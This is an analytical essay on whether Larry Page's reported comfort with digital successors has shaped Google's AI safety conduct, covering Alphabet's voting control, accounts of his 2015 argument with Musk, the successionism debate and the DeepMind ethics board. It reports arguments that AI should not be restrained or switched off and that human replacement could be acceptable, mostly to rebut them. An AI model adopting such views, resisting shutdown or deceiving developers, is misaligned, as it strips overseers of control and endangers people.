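# Larry Page's views on digital successors and Google's AI safety conduct

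## The people, the company and the question

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998. Alphabet, its parent since 2015, describes Google as the largest of its companies (Alphabet, 2026). Google is also one of the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, which it sells as Gemini. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has said that Page called him a "specieist" for siding with humans against the digital minds that might one day outdo them. Reports have linked Brin to a similar attitude. Page and Brin together hold most of the votes in Alphabet, so this attitude could matter well beyond a private quarrel with Musk. The question is whether it has affected what Google does about AI safety.

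### Who has run what

The founders' positions appear in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before their yearly vote.

| Period | Page | Brin |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 to July 2001 | Chief executive of Google (and chief financial officer until July 2002) | President of Google and chairman of its board |
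| July 2001 to April 2011 | President, Products | President, Technology |
| April 2011 to October 2015 | Chief executive of Google | President of Google (from May 2011) |
| October 2015 to December 2019 | Chief executive of Alphabet | President of Alphabet |
| Since December 2019 | Director, no executive post | Director, no executive post |

Page was Google's chief executive in 2014, when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Alphabet's chief executive in 2018, when Google published its first rules for AI work. He held neither job in February 2025, when Google rewrote those rules.

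Both men have been directors since 1998. The board has ten members and is chaired by John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. Page chairs the board's executive committee, whose other members are Brin and the current chief executive. This committee is meant to handle "certain high-level business and strategic matters", but Alphabet reports that it did not meet in 2025. The full board met eight times that year and every director attended at least three quarters of the meetings, so Page attended at least six. Neither founder sits on the Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025, is open only to independent directors, and met once that year.

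Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, joined Google in 2004 and has led it since October 2015 and Alphabet since December 2019. For most of his tenure, Google had two separate AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after selling it to Google for around $650 million, according to NDTV. Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011, operated separately in the United States. Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind in 2023, with Hassabis at its head. In August 2026 Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit's daily operations, reporting to Pichai, according to *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (Nusca, 2026).

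### What the founders' votes can do

Alphabet has three kinds of share. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none, except where the law requires one. On April 6, 2026, Page owned 46.5 percent of the Class B shares and Brin 42.9 percent, which gave Page 27.4 percent of all votes and Brin 25.3 percent. Together they held a majority of 52.7 percent.

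This control is hard to erode. Class B makes up only 6.9 percent of Alphabet's shares but 58.9 percent of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a vendor of data on company filings. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so even very large stock awards don't change the balance of votes. When the company sold new shares later in the year, the prospectus (Alphabet, 2026) put Class B's portion of the votes after the sale at 58.83 percent. The one real way the founders' control can shrink is if they sell their Class B shares, which the prospectus says turn into Class A shares when sold and so lose their extra votes.

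The founders' votes matter mainly because they can determine who sits on the board. Shareholders elect every director each year, and Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a candidate to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Holders of 91.3 percent of the votes took part in June 2026, so Page and Brin held about 58 percent of the votes present. Shareholders can also remove a director, with or without cause. The board appoints the executive officers, who serve at its discretion. If the founders agree with each other, they can therefore choose the directors and, through them, replace Pichai. Pichai has no comparable protection, since his own shares carry far less than one percent of the vote.

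They can also defeat any proposal from other shareholders. In June 2026 the founders' shares defeated a proposal to give every share one vote, which received 31.10 percent support. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support would have been about 96 percent without Class B, assuming every Class B share voted as the board advised.

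They did not decide the votes on AI. A proposal to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter won 3.73 percent of the vote, and by the same estimate only 11.5 percent of the votes outside Class B. The most popular AI proposal, on oversight of the data that Google uses for training, won an estimated 37.6 percent of the votes outside Class B and would have failed even without Class B. These results count against a simple picture in which shareholders keep demanding more oversight of AI and two founders keep voting it down. But none of the proposals dealt specifically with AI systems escaping human control, so they are poor evidence of what outside investors think about that danger.

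The larger limit on voting control is that most of the decisions that matter for AI safety never come to a shareholder vote. Pichai, the head of Google DeepMind and the people under them decide whether a model is safe to release and how many researchers work on safety. A founder without an executive post can still influence those decisions through the board or by calling the people who make them. Managers may also guess what he wants and act on it without being asked, which would leave almost no trace. The share register can therefore show that Page and Brin were able to shape a decision, but not whether they did.

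### The ideas in dispute

A *digital successor* is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that takes over humanity's leading place in the world. *Successionism* is the view that such a replacement would be good, or at least acceptable. This is a value judgment, so someone who only predicts the replacement is not a successionist. Many of the people most frightened of AI think machines may replace humanity, and they regard that as the worst thing that could happen. Hoping that digital minds will exist and do well isn't enough to make someone a successionist either, since they may want those minds to exist alongside people.

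*Speciesism* means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word well known in the 1970s by arguing that if a pig and a person suffer equally, their suffering matters equally. Musk says Page accused him of speciesism for favouring humans over digital minds. Extending the word this way assumes that digital minds have interests, and a machine that experiences nothing may have none. Even accepting that premise does not commit someone to successionism, because giving all interests equal weight includes the interest that eight billion people have in staying alive and keeping some say over their world. The case for replacing humans needs a further claim, for example that digital minds would be so numerous, or would live so much better, that their interests would outweigh human ones.

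*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Google's AI leaders describe it as a goal. Hassabis said he changed jobs in 2026 because AGI was close, and Kavukcuoglu calls it DeepMind's guiding ambition. An AGI need not be a successor, because one that reliably does what people ask leaves people in charge. This makes *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, very important. *Loss of control* is the risk that a system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it.

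Digital successors could gain power because people lost control of them or because people chose to hand it over. Someone who would welcome a deliberate handover to minds he admired might still be appalled by an accidental one to minds he didn't. It is therefore hard to infer a person's attitude to safety from his attitude to successors.

### What it would take to show an influence

Suppose that Page does hold successionist views, and that Google has at times done less about safety than its critics wanted. The two facts could sit side by side with no connection between them. To show that a leader's belief shaped a company's conduct, one needs all of the following:

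1. The leader held the belief, at the time of the decision.
2. The leader had a say in the decision.
3. The company acted differently from the way it would have acted under someone without the belief.

The best evidence of what a leader believes is their own words, especially if they wrote them down or said them to an audience. An account from someone who argued against the leader is weaker evidence, though it is stronger if other witnesses agree. The table of posts is a starting point for judging whether Page had a say in what the company did. A chief executive is responsible for the company's actions, so Page was clearly responsible for the largest decisions up to 2019. For later years, showing that he had a say requires more specific evidence, such as a meeting, an instruction or a memo to staff.

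The hardest requirement to meet is showing that Page's views made a difference, because nobody can rerun Google's history under another founder. The nearest substitute is to compare Google with its rivals, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Leaders of both have publicly warned that AI could escape human control. If their companies made the same choice as Google, it is hard to attribute that choice to Page's philosophy.

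A company's refusal to let an outside body supervise its AI is weaker evidence of a successionist belief if other companies would often refuse too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight in ten companies with a successionist in charge would refuse, as would six in ten other companies. Someone who began with even odds that a successionist belief was at work should move only to odds of eight to six, or about 57 percent, after learning of a refusal. If only one in ten of the other companies would refuse, that person should move to eight to one, or about 89 percent.

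Rivals are still an imperfect comparison for Google. Google already had a huge, profitable business to protect, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to win investors and build a reputation from nothing. The companies also react to one another. NDTV describes the 2023 merger of Google's laboratories as following the launch of ChatGPT, which had caught Google off guard. If the companies are all rushing to keep up with one another, similar conduct may only mean that competition has outweighed their leaders' beliefs.

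The reasons people gave at the time, in emails, minutes or sworn testimony, therefore matter too. They are better evidence than recollections from years later, when the speakers may have fallen out or gone to court. Public announcements from the time also deserve some suspicion. Hassabis told staff in 2026 that he was changing jobs because AGI was near, but at the time Google's flagship model was overdue and several of its best-known researchers were leaving. Alphabet did not explain the timing.

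### What comfort with digital successors would predict

A leader who is comfortable with digital successors has less reason than others to fear losing control of AI. If that attitude shaped Google's conduct, we would expect the company to put less effort than its rivals into preventing loss of control. It would have fewer people working on the problem, test for dangerous abilities later or less thoroughly, and set looser rules about when to stop. This prediction is uncertain, because a successionist who cares which minds take over has a motive to work on alignment, and any company that sells software wants the software to obey. Most of Google's managers also may not share the founders' outlook. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports Kavukcuoglu as saying that Google would keep humans overseeing the use of AI to improve AI because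 of concerns about losing control. This is one executive's statement of intent, and only the company's practice can show whether Google follows it.

One would also expect reluctance to accept outside checks on AGI. An independent board with the power to halt a project protects against disaster, but somebody who doesn't expect the disaster, or wouldn't regard it as one, would see only a drawback. However, such reluctance also has a strong ordinary explanation, since companies seldom let outsiders govern something they have paid for. Alphabet's directors opposed all ten shareholder proposals in 2026, on subjects including climate targets, immigration policy and voting rights, and one doesn't need a theory about digital minds to explain that. A refusal would be significant evidence if it concerned AGI in particular, if rivals had accepted a similar check, or if someone had written down that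 humans ought not to stand in the way.

The link between Google's military work and successionism is not obvious, though many critics treat that work as a sign of the same carelessness. Armies buy AI to serve human purposes and expect it to follow orders. A leader who would be horrified by digital successors could sign a military contract out of patriotism, and a leader with no views on the subject could sign it for the money. A successionist might or might not sign it. The contract is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, of a leader's views on digital successors, unless the people who approved it recorded reasons related to such successors.

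## What Page and Brin are reported to have said about digital minds

Most of the evidence about Page's view of digital successors comes from other people, and much of it concerns one argument he had with Musk at a party in Napa Valley, California. People who have described the argument agree that Page accused Musk of prejudice in favour of humans, but they disagree about the year, his exact words and how extreme his position was.

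### The argument in Napa Valley

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest, gives the most detailed eyewitness account. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he dates the party to July 18, 2015, and names Musk and his then wife, Talulah, as the hosts. Tegmark and Page had dinner with their wives and discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk debated the future of AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

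According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and would need to be digital to do so. His main worries were that excessive fear of AI would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of AI that went against Google's slogan "Don't be evil". Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page sometimes called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who treats certain life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon instead of carbon.

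Tegmark is the best witness, because he heard the argument himself and published his account under his own name about two years later. But he wasn't neutral. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which promotes research on AI safety, and Musk gave $10 million for such research after the institute's conference in 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum. Tegmark told Science Friday that he had "worked a great deal with Elon Musk", and his publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises the book with Musk's praise. Still, he writes affectionately of Page, describing a thoughtful, soft-spoken man who defended his position eloquently although he seemed outnumbered, which suggests he didn't mean to harm Page. A bigger concern is that Tegmark may have made Page's position tidier than it was, because he uses Page to introduce one of the book's three schools of thought about AI, which Tegmark himself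 labeled "digital utopianism".

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 people for *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, including two guests at the party where Page and Musk argued. They date the argument to July 2015, on the first night of a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. In their account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing, and finally called Musk a specieist.

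This supports Tegmark on the year, the place and the insult, but it may not be independent, since the reporters don't name the two guests and Tegmark could be one of them. They also report that Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, was speaking in a whisper, outdoors, late at night, to a crowd, which makes the exact wording doubtful. A listener could easily have caught the general idea and missed a qualification. Many guests apparently found the exchange startling but amusing, and saw it as the sort of abstruse debate people in Silicon Valley have at parties. People sometimes defend a position more fiercely at a party than they would at work.

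*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, makes Page sound colder. In this account, Musk warns that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk says that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page finds this sentimental, asks why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable, and calls Musk a "specist". Isaacson interviewed Musk at length and names no other guest as a source for the exchange, so it is probably Musk's recollection.

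The two accounts are hard to reconcile on consciousness. In Tegmark's, Page thinks it doesn't matter whether machines are conscious, while in Isaacson's he relies on the possibility that they are. Page could have said both, in one evening or over several years, but the two positions lead to very different moral views.

### 2013 or 2015

Isaacson places the party in 2013. Tegmark gives an exact day in 2015, the Times reporters agree on the month, and Musk told a court in 2026 that the conversation took place in 2015, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The argument that other guests heard therefore very likely took place in 2015. Fox Business, in *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, also gives 2013, but it was summarizing Isaacson's book, so it isn't independent evidence. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* refers to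 a conversation in 2017, apparently confusing the party with the publication of Tegmark's book.

The difference matters because Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In Isaacson's order of events, Page's indifference to human survival helps explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. If the argument took place in July 2015, it can't explain Musk's attempt, and the best evidence of Page's beliefs dates from a year and a half after the purchase.

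Page may have thought the same way in 2013. Isaacson writes that Musk often stayed at Page's house and raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in late-night conversations, and that Page was dismissive. Page could have used the insult more than once, and Isaacson or Musk could have merged two arguments into one. But these conversations were private, and the accounts of them seem to come from Musk.

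Musk has also given different reasons for the end of the friendship. The Times quotes him calling the insult "the last straw" and reports that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But according to Fortune, Musk told Isaacson that Page felt betrayed because Musk had recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's top AI scientists, for OpenAI, and that Page "refused to hang out with me anymore". By that account, Musk has spent years describing the beliefs of a former friend who cut him off.

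### Musk's later versions and the trial

Musk told the story often in 2023. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that Page wanted digital superintelligence, a kind of "digital god", as soon as possible. He also said that "at least my perception" was that Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough, a qualification that later retellings often omit. In May he told CNBC that Page "was quite cavalier" about the danger. In these statements, which Fortune collected, Musk described Page as careless about a risk, but not as someone who would welcome the result. Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, that year, so he had a commercial reason to present Google's leadership as reckless.

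Musk went further in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, and he accused its leaders of betraying its original purpose as a charity. The Indian Express, in *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, quotes him as testifying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", and called him a speciesist when he said that was insane.

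This is much stronger than anything in the earlier accounts. Neither Tegmark nor the Times reporters describe Page as accepting human extinction. Isaacson's version comes closest, because Page responds to a warning that included extinction with his remark about the next stage of evolution, but he asks only why it would matter if machines *surpassed* humans.

Other reports of the same testimony are milder. In Roytburg's account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he objected to Musk putting the survival of humanity above that of AI, and Mint, in *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, reports that he objected to Musk's "being pro-human". Musk testified for more than seven hours and reporters picked out different sentences, so the differences show how easily the story changes between summaries, not that Musk contradicted himself.

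Musk testified under oath, which discourages lying but doesn't improve his memory of a conversation eleven years earlier. He had by then told the story so many times that Axios, in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), called it "oft-told". The story also helped his case, because the more alarming Google's leadership looked in 2015, the more sense it made for him to fund a charity to oppose it. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk was suing out of "sour grapes" after losing a struggle for control. Under cross-examination, Musk admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. That admission makes him less convincing as a disinterested guardian of AI safety, though it has no bearing on whether he remembers Page correctly.

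On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jury deliberated for less than two hours, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, according to the Associated Press in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). Because the verdict was about a deadline, the court did not rule on what Musk had said about Page. The judge had also made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI, the Associated Press noted in *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

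### Which of the claims are successionist

The accounts attribute several different claims to Page, and one can hold most of them without thinking that humanity's replacement would be acceptable.

| Claim attributed to Page | Who attributes it to him | Is it successionist? |
|---|---|---|
| If machines surpass humans, that is simply the next stage of evolution | Isaacson | The prediction isn't. The remark is, if it means that losing humans wouldn't matter |
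| Humans will merge with machines | Metz and colleagues | No, if people carry on in a new form |
| Many kinds of intelligence will compete, and the best will win | Metz and colleagues | Only if he expected that humans might lose and accepted it |
| Digital life is the natural and desirable next step | Tegmark | Not necessarily, since digital minds could spread through the galaxy while humans remain |
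| People should not restrain digital minds | Tegmark | No, though it gives up the main way of preventing a takeover |
| Favouring humans over digital minds is a prejudice | All of them, and Musk | No, since a fair-minded person would still count human lives |
| Human extinction would be fine if AI survived | Musk, in court | Yes |

Page could have held most of these views either as an optimist, who thought digital minds would be good for everyone and that Musk was imagining a danger, or as a successionist, who thought the danger was real but not very important. Tegmark's account fits an optimist better. In it, Musk kept asking Page why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy what people value, which makes most sense if Page was denying that it would. Roytburg's summary of the testimony, which includes a prediction of utopia, also fits an optimist. But in Isaacson's version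 Page doesn't dispute the danger, and in Musk's courtroom version he accepts the worst outcome outright.

Either belief could make a chief executive careless about loss of control, so Musk's word "cavalier" doesn't help to decide between them. Evidence that AI systems deceive their developers, or resist being switched off, would give an optimist a reason to change his mind, but a successionist might ask only whether those systems were the sort of minds he wanted to see take over.

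Page very probably called Musk a specieist, or something close to it. In 2015 he probably also believed that digital minds should develop freely and that the result would be good. The evidence that he was comfortable with humans disappearing is weak. It consists mainly of Musk's testimony and one ambiguous remark in Isaacson's book, and Musk was probably the source of that remark too.

### What Page and Brin have said for themselves

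One of Page's public remarks is some evidence against the harshest version of the views attributed to him. In a conversation with the broadcaster Charlie Rose at TED in 2014, Page said that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Fortune quotes him as saying that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and that "that's a worthy goal". Backing up humanity means keeping a second population alive elsewhere in case a catastrophe destroys the first. Someone who thought human extinction would be fine so long as machines survived would have little reason to call this worthy.

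The remark is weak evidence of Page's views. He was praising a friend, and his larger point was that a company can do philanthropic work. He could also have wanted people to survive an asteroid strike and still been happy for digital minds to take over later. But the remark doesn't fit easily with Isaacson's chronology, in which Page had dismissed Musk's attachment to human consciousness as sentimental nonsense the year before.

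It is unclear from the main accounts of the quarrel whether Page accepts the story. Tegmark, Isaacson and the Times reporters describe what he said but quote no comment from him on whether they have it right, and Roytburg's report on the testimony includes no reply from him either. His silence in those accounts doesn't amount to an admission, because he has little to gain by reopening an argument from a birthday party, however accurate the story is.

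The evidence that Brin holds a similar attitude is much weaker. He plays no part in the argument as Tegmark, Isaacson and the Times reporters describe it. In the testimony that The Indian Express reports, Musk mentions him only as joining Page in repeated attempts to keep Sutskever at Google, which any employer might do with a prized researcher. Founding a company with Page does not show that Brin shares his philosophy either, since co-founders can work together for decades and disagree about the distant future. Brin's later memos to Google's staff about AI concern how he wants the company to compete, not whether AI should replace humans. Without a statement in which Brin himself accepts the replacement of humans, there is no good reason to call him a successionist.

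### The speciesism argument

Page's charge against Musk deserves an answer whatever his exact words were, because other influential people make it too. Slashdot quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay on what its author calls the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", people in the AI industry who don't mind the thought of AI pushing humanity aside. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the essay's author that few people believe this but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

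1. Some future digital minds will be conscious and have interests of their own.
2. A being's interests matter equally whatever the being is made of.
3. It is therefore a prejudice to give human interests extra weight merely because they are human.
4. Digital minds could be far more numerous and capable than humans, and could live in places where humans can't.
5. A future that belongs to digital minds would therefore be at least as good as a human one, and people shouldn't hold it back.

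A serious argument for this view uses a thought experiment in which doctors replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work. She talks, remembers and jokes just as before, and she never notices a change. It would be odd to say her life stopped mattering at the five-billionth chip. If the material makes no difference in her case, it is hard to see why it should for a mind that began as software.

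Our galaxy contains at least a hundred billion stars, and human bodies are badly suited to travelling between them. If Page is right that life can spread only in digital form, then nearly all the good lives that could ever be lived would be digital, and preventing them out of fear would be a terrible loss. There is also some historical reason to distrust our instincts here, since people have often been sure that only their own kind really mattered, and their descendants have often been ashamed of them.

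Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, compares AIs to children. He asked whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. He also said that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that it would be OK for humans to go if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discusses Page's quarrel with Musk in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). He doesn't reject digital successors on principle, and says he can imagine futures that would put him on either side. His first worry is that consciousness might disappear from the universe if they replaced us. Consciousness may be a basic feature of processing information, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us would have it, or it may belong to only a few of the many useful ways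 of processing information. In humans it seems closely connected to brain waves, and Alexander points out that existing AIs have nothing like them.

The story of the woman with the chips supports the idea that a faithful copy of a human brain would be conscious, but it doesn't remove this worry, because engineers aren't making faithful copies of brains. A system can write a moving letter without working anything like a human writer. So consciousness can't be the red herring Page reportedly took it for. The charge of speciesism depends on it, and a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing might contain no good lives. Page could reply that intelligence or achievement has value without any experience, but that would no longer be a complaint about prejudice.

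**Whether they would carry on anything that humans value.** Alexander contrasts two futures. In one, digital minds have hopes, factions, art and monuments, and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between. Some things that people value would probably survive in almost any intelligent system, such as physics, which even the paperclip-maker needs. Music and art might not, because music seems to be a by-product of how the human brain works, and much art may come from a desire to impress other people. Ruthless optimization for another goal could remove both. Alexander would also be happier with successors who were clearly separate individuals, but it isn't obvious that many copies of one AI working together would be more like a nation than a hive.

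The prediction that many kinds of intelligence will compete and "the best" will win has a serious problem, because a contest for resources selects whatever is best at getting resources, and that winner needn't be kind, happy or interesting. The Wall Street Journal's essayist reasonably describes the doctrine as a version of "might makes right". Page's side can answer that humans also won a brutal contest, and that it produced love and music. It did, but the contestants were social animals who had to raise helpless children and get along with their neighbours, and software that can copy itself in seconds doesn't have to do either.

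Humans who merged with the machines might be among the winners of open competition. Musk hopes for something like this, and told the court that his brain-chip company, Neuralink, aims at "AI-human symbiosis". Alexander thinks it won't happen by default. People haven't merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even where surgeons could have managed it. In chess, teams of strong players and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but now the human adds nothing. Chess is a narrow game, and a deeply rebuilt brain might keep up better than a grandmaster with a laptop. But if merging slowed the machine down, free competition would tend to eliminate the merged beings along with everyone else, so Page's two reported predictions, merging and open competition, work against each other.

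**Is it a prejudice to prefer one's own kind?** Musk accepted the label "specist". In Isaacson's account he answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", and Fox Business reports that he said "I'm fully a specist" in the Carlson interview. His reply is appealing but incomplete, because a racist could say the same sort of thing about his race. Musk needs some reason why loyalty to humanity is more like loyalty to one's family, which most people admire, than loyalty to one's race. Even then, loyalty has limits, since a father may rescue his own child first but may not enslave the neighbours' children to make his own more comfortable.

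Alexander has a better answer, which doesn't require humans to be special. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Nearly everyone would still want humanity to fight back, and Alexander bets that even Page would. We also wouldn't call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Any being has a right to its life and liberty, and an attacker's greater intelligence doesn't excuse the attack. This principle isn't prejudiced against digital minds, because a conscious one could appeal to the same right if humans set out to destroy it.

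The comparison with an invasion holds even though, as a defender of Page might object, he wanted to set digital minds free and never proposed an invasion. When one species drives another to extinction, it is usually by taking its land and food, not out of hatred. Competition for resources with vastly more capable rivals could kill people just as surely as a hostile fleet, and people would have just as good a reason to resist.

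Alexander's answer does not cover every case. Suppose people gradually had fewer children, left more and more of the world to digital minds they admired, and died out over several centuries without anyone forcing them. This need not violate anyone's rights, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with it except that humanity would be gone. Many people would still consider that a tragedy. Others would feel as they do about growing old and leaving their house to their grandchildren. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement if it didn't come by force.

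Page also seems right that enslaving conscious digital minds would be wrong. Sutton's comparison with children strongly supports this, but it doesn't show that developers should leave AI unrestrained, since parents constantly restrain small children and societies restrain dangerous adults. Musk used the same comparison in court, where he said that you can't control a very clever child who has grown up, but you can instil good values beforehand. Developers have much more influence than parents because they decide what kind of mind to create, and choosing not to create one that would want to kill people doesn't harm that mind.

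The weakest point in Page's reported position is his confidence that things will go well if people just leave digital minds alone. Alexander argues that the kind of AI he would willingly leave the future to won't appear by default, and that making a successor worth being proud of takes the same kind of work as making an AI people can trust.

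## The 2014 sale of DeepMind and the safety board's only meeting

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, while Page was Google's chief executive. In return, DeepMind's founders demanded a board to oversee their most dangerous technology. The sale is therefore early evidence of how Page treated outside checks on AGI.

### Why DeepMind's founders sold

Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander obsessed with AGI. They raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. Musk invested $5 million in the company after meeting Hassabis in 2012, and Isaacson writes that he did so to monitor its work.

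Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to stop its technology becoming dangerous. Then large companies began to compete for AI researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, auctioned himself and two of his students from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues report that this competition convinced Hassabis he had no choice but to sell.

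Hassabis was also running short of patient investors. By late 2012, Thiel was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which covers Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising and resigned himself to giving up a good deal of control.

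Hodson disagrees that Hassabis had to sell. He says DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have enough money to continue but not enough to outbid Google for researchers like Hinton. But if Hodson is right, the founders could have refused to sell and were in a good position to insist on conditions.

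Musk, who later tried hardest to stop the sale, may have helped start it by describing DeepMind to Page a few weeks after first talking with Hassabis. Page saw a demonstration of DeepMind's software learning to play Atari video games and wanted to buy the company. He had already given Alan Eustace, a senior Google executive, nearly unlimited money to hire AI experts. Hodson adds that Page's father studied neural networks in the 1960s, and that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Page therefore had reason to want DeepMind regardless of his views on digital successors.

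Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did, but Metz and colleagues report that he wouldn't accept their conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that the company chose Google over a richer offer partly because of the promised board, although he admitted that he hadn't been privy to the negotiations. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer thinks Google's main attraction was computing power, since it could credibly promise enough of it. The board was probably one of several reasons for choosing Google, and it may not have been the biggest.

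Musk heard about Google's plans at the end of 2013. According to Isaacson, Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal, and during a party in Los Angeles they hid in a closet and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis. Musk told him that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. Mallaby describes the effort less flatteringly, as an attempt by Musk to buy DeepMind for himself, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", and says that Musk was still bitter about the rejection a year later. Both accounts can be true, since the obvious way to keep DeepMind from Page was to buy it first. But in Mallaby's version Musk was a losing bidder, which is relevant because the harshest verdict on the board that Google then set up comes from him.

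The best supported price for DeepMind is about $650 million. Metz and colleagues give $650 million, and the Guardian gives £400 million. At the exchange rate that Metz and colleagues use for Thiel's 2010 investment, £400 million is about $643 million, so these are almost certainly the same price in two currencies. Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) reported "more than $500 million" on the day the news broke, which is consistent with that price. Hodson's $600 million may be a rounder estimate. Mizroch's *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, a 2015 Wall Street Journal article, gives about $400 million, which looks like the British figure with the wrong currency sign.

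### What Google promised

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders asked that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee the company's AGI technology.

There is good evidence that Google agreed to a board of some kind. Efrati reported it when the sale became public, citing two people familiar with the deal, and Hassabis and Suleyman both later confirmed that the board existed. It is much less certain that Google was legally bound to give the board any power. Hodson reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London, in the year before the sale. Under this contract, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created. Hodson's source, an unnamed person familiar with the transaction, said that this gave DeepMind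 solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable work. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

So the board was probably a contract term, but what we know of the contract's wording comes from one anonymous person, who seems to have seen it from DeepMind's side. The reported wording also leaves a large gap, because it gives the board control only of AGI, which nobody had built in 2014. Until somebody did, Google could apparently buy, direct and sell everything DeepMind made without giving the board a say or breaking the agreement. Hodson also doesn't describe how anyone would decide that a system had become an AGI, which a company and its overseers could argue about for years.

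The evidence that the military ban was legally binding is weaker. Mizroch, drawing largely on remarks by Suleyman, reports that Google couldn't allow military or intelligence use of DeepMind's AI work, and Metz and colleagues call the ban a condition of the sale. Neither report cites a written clause, and Hodson's description of the contract covers only AGI. It is safest to say that Google made a commitment whose legal force is unknown. This became important when Google later took on military work.

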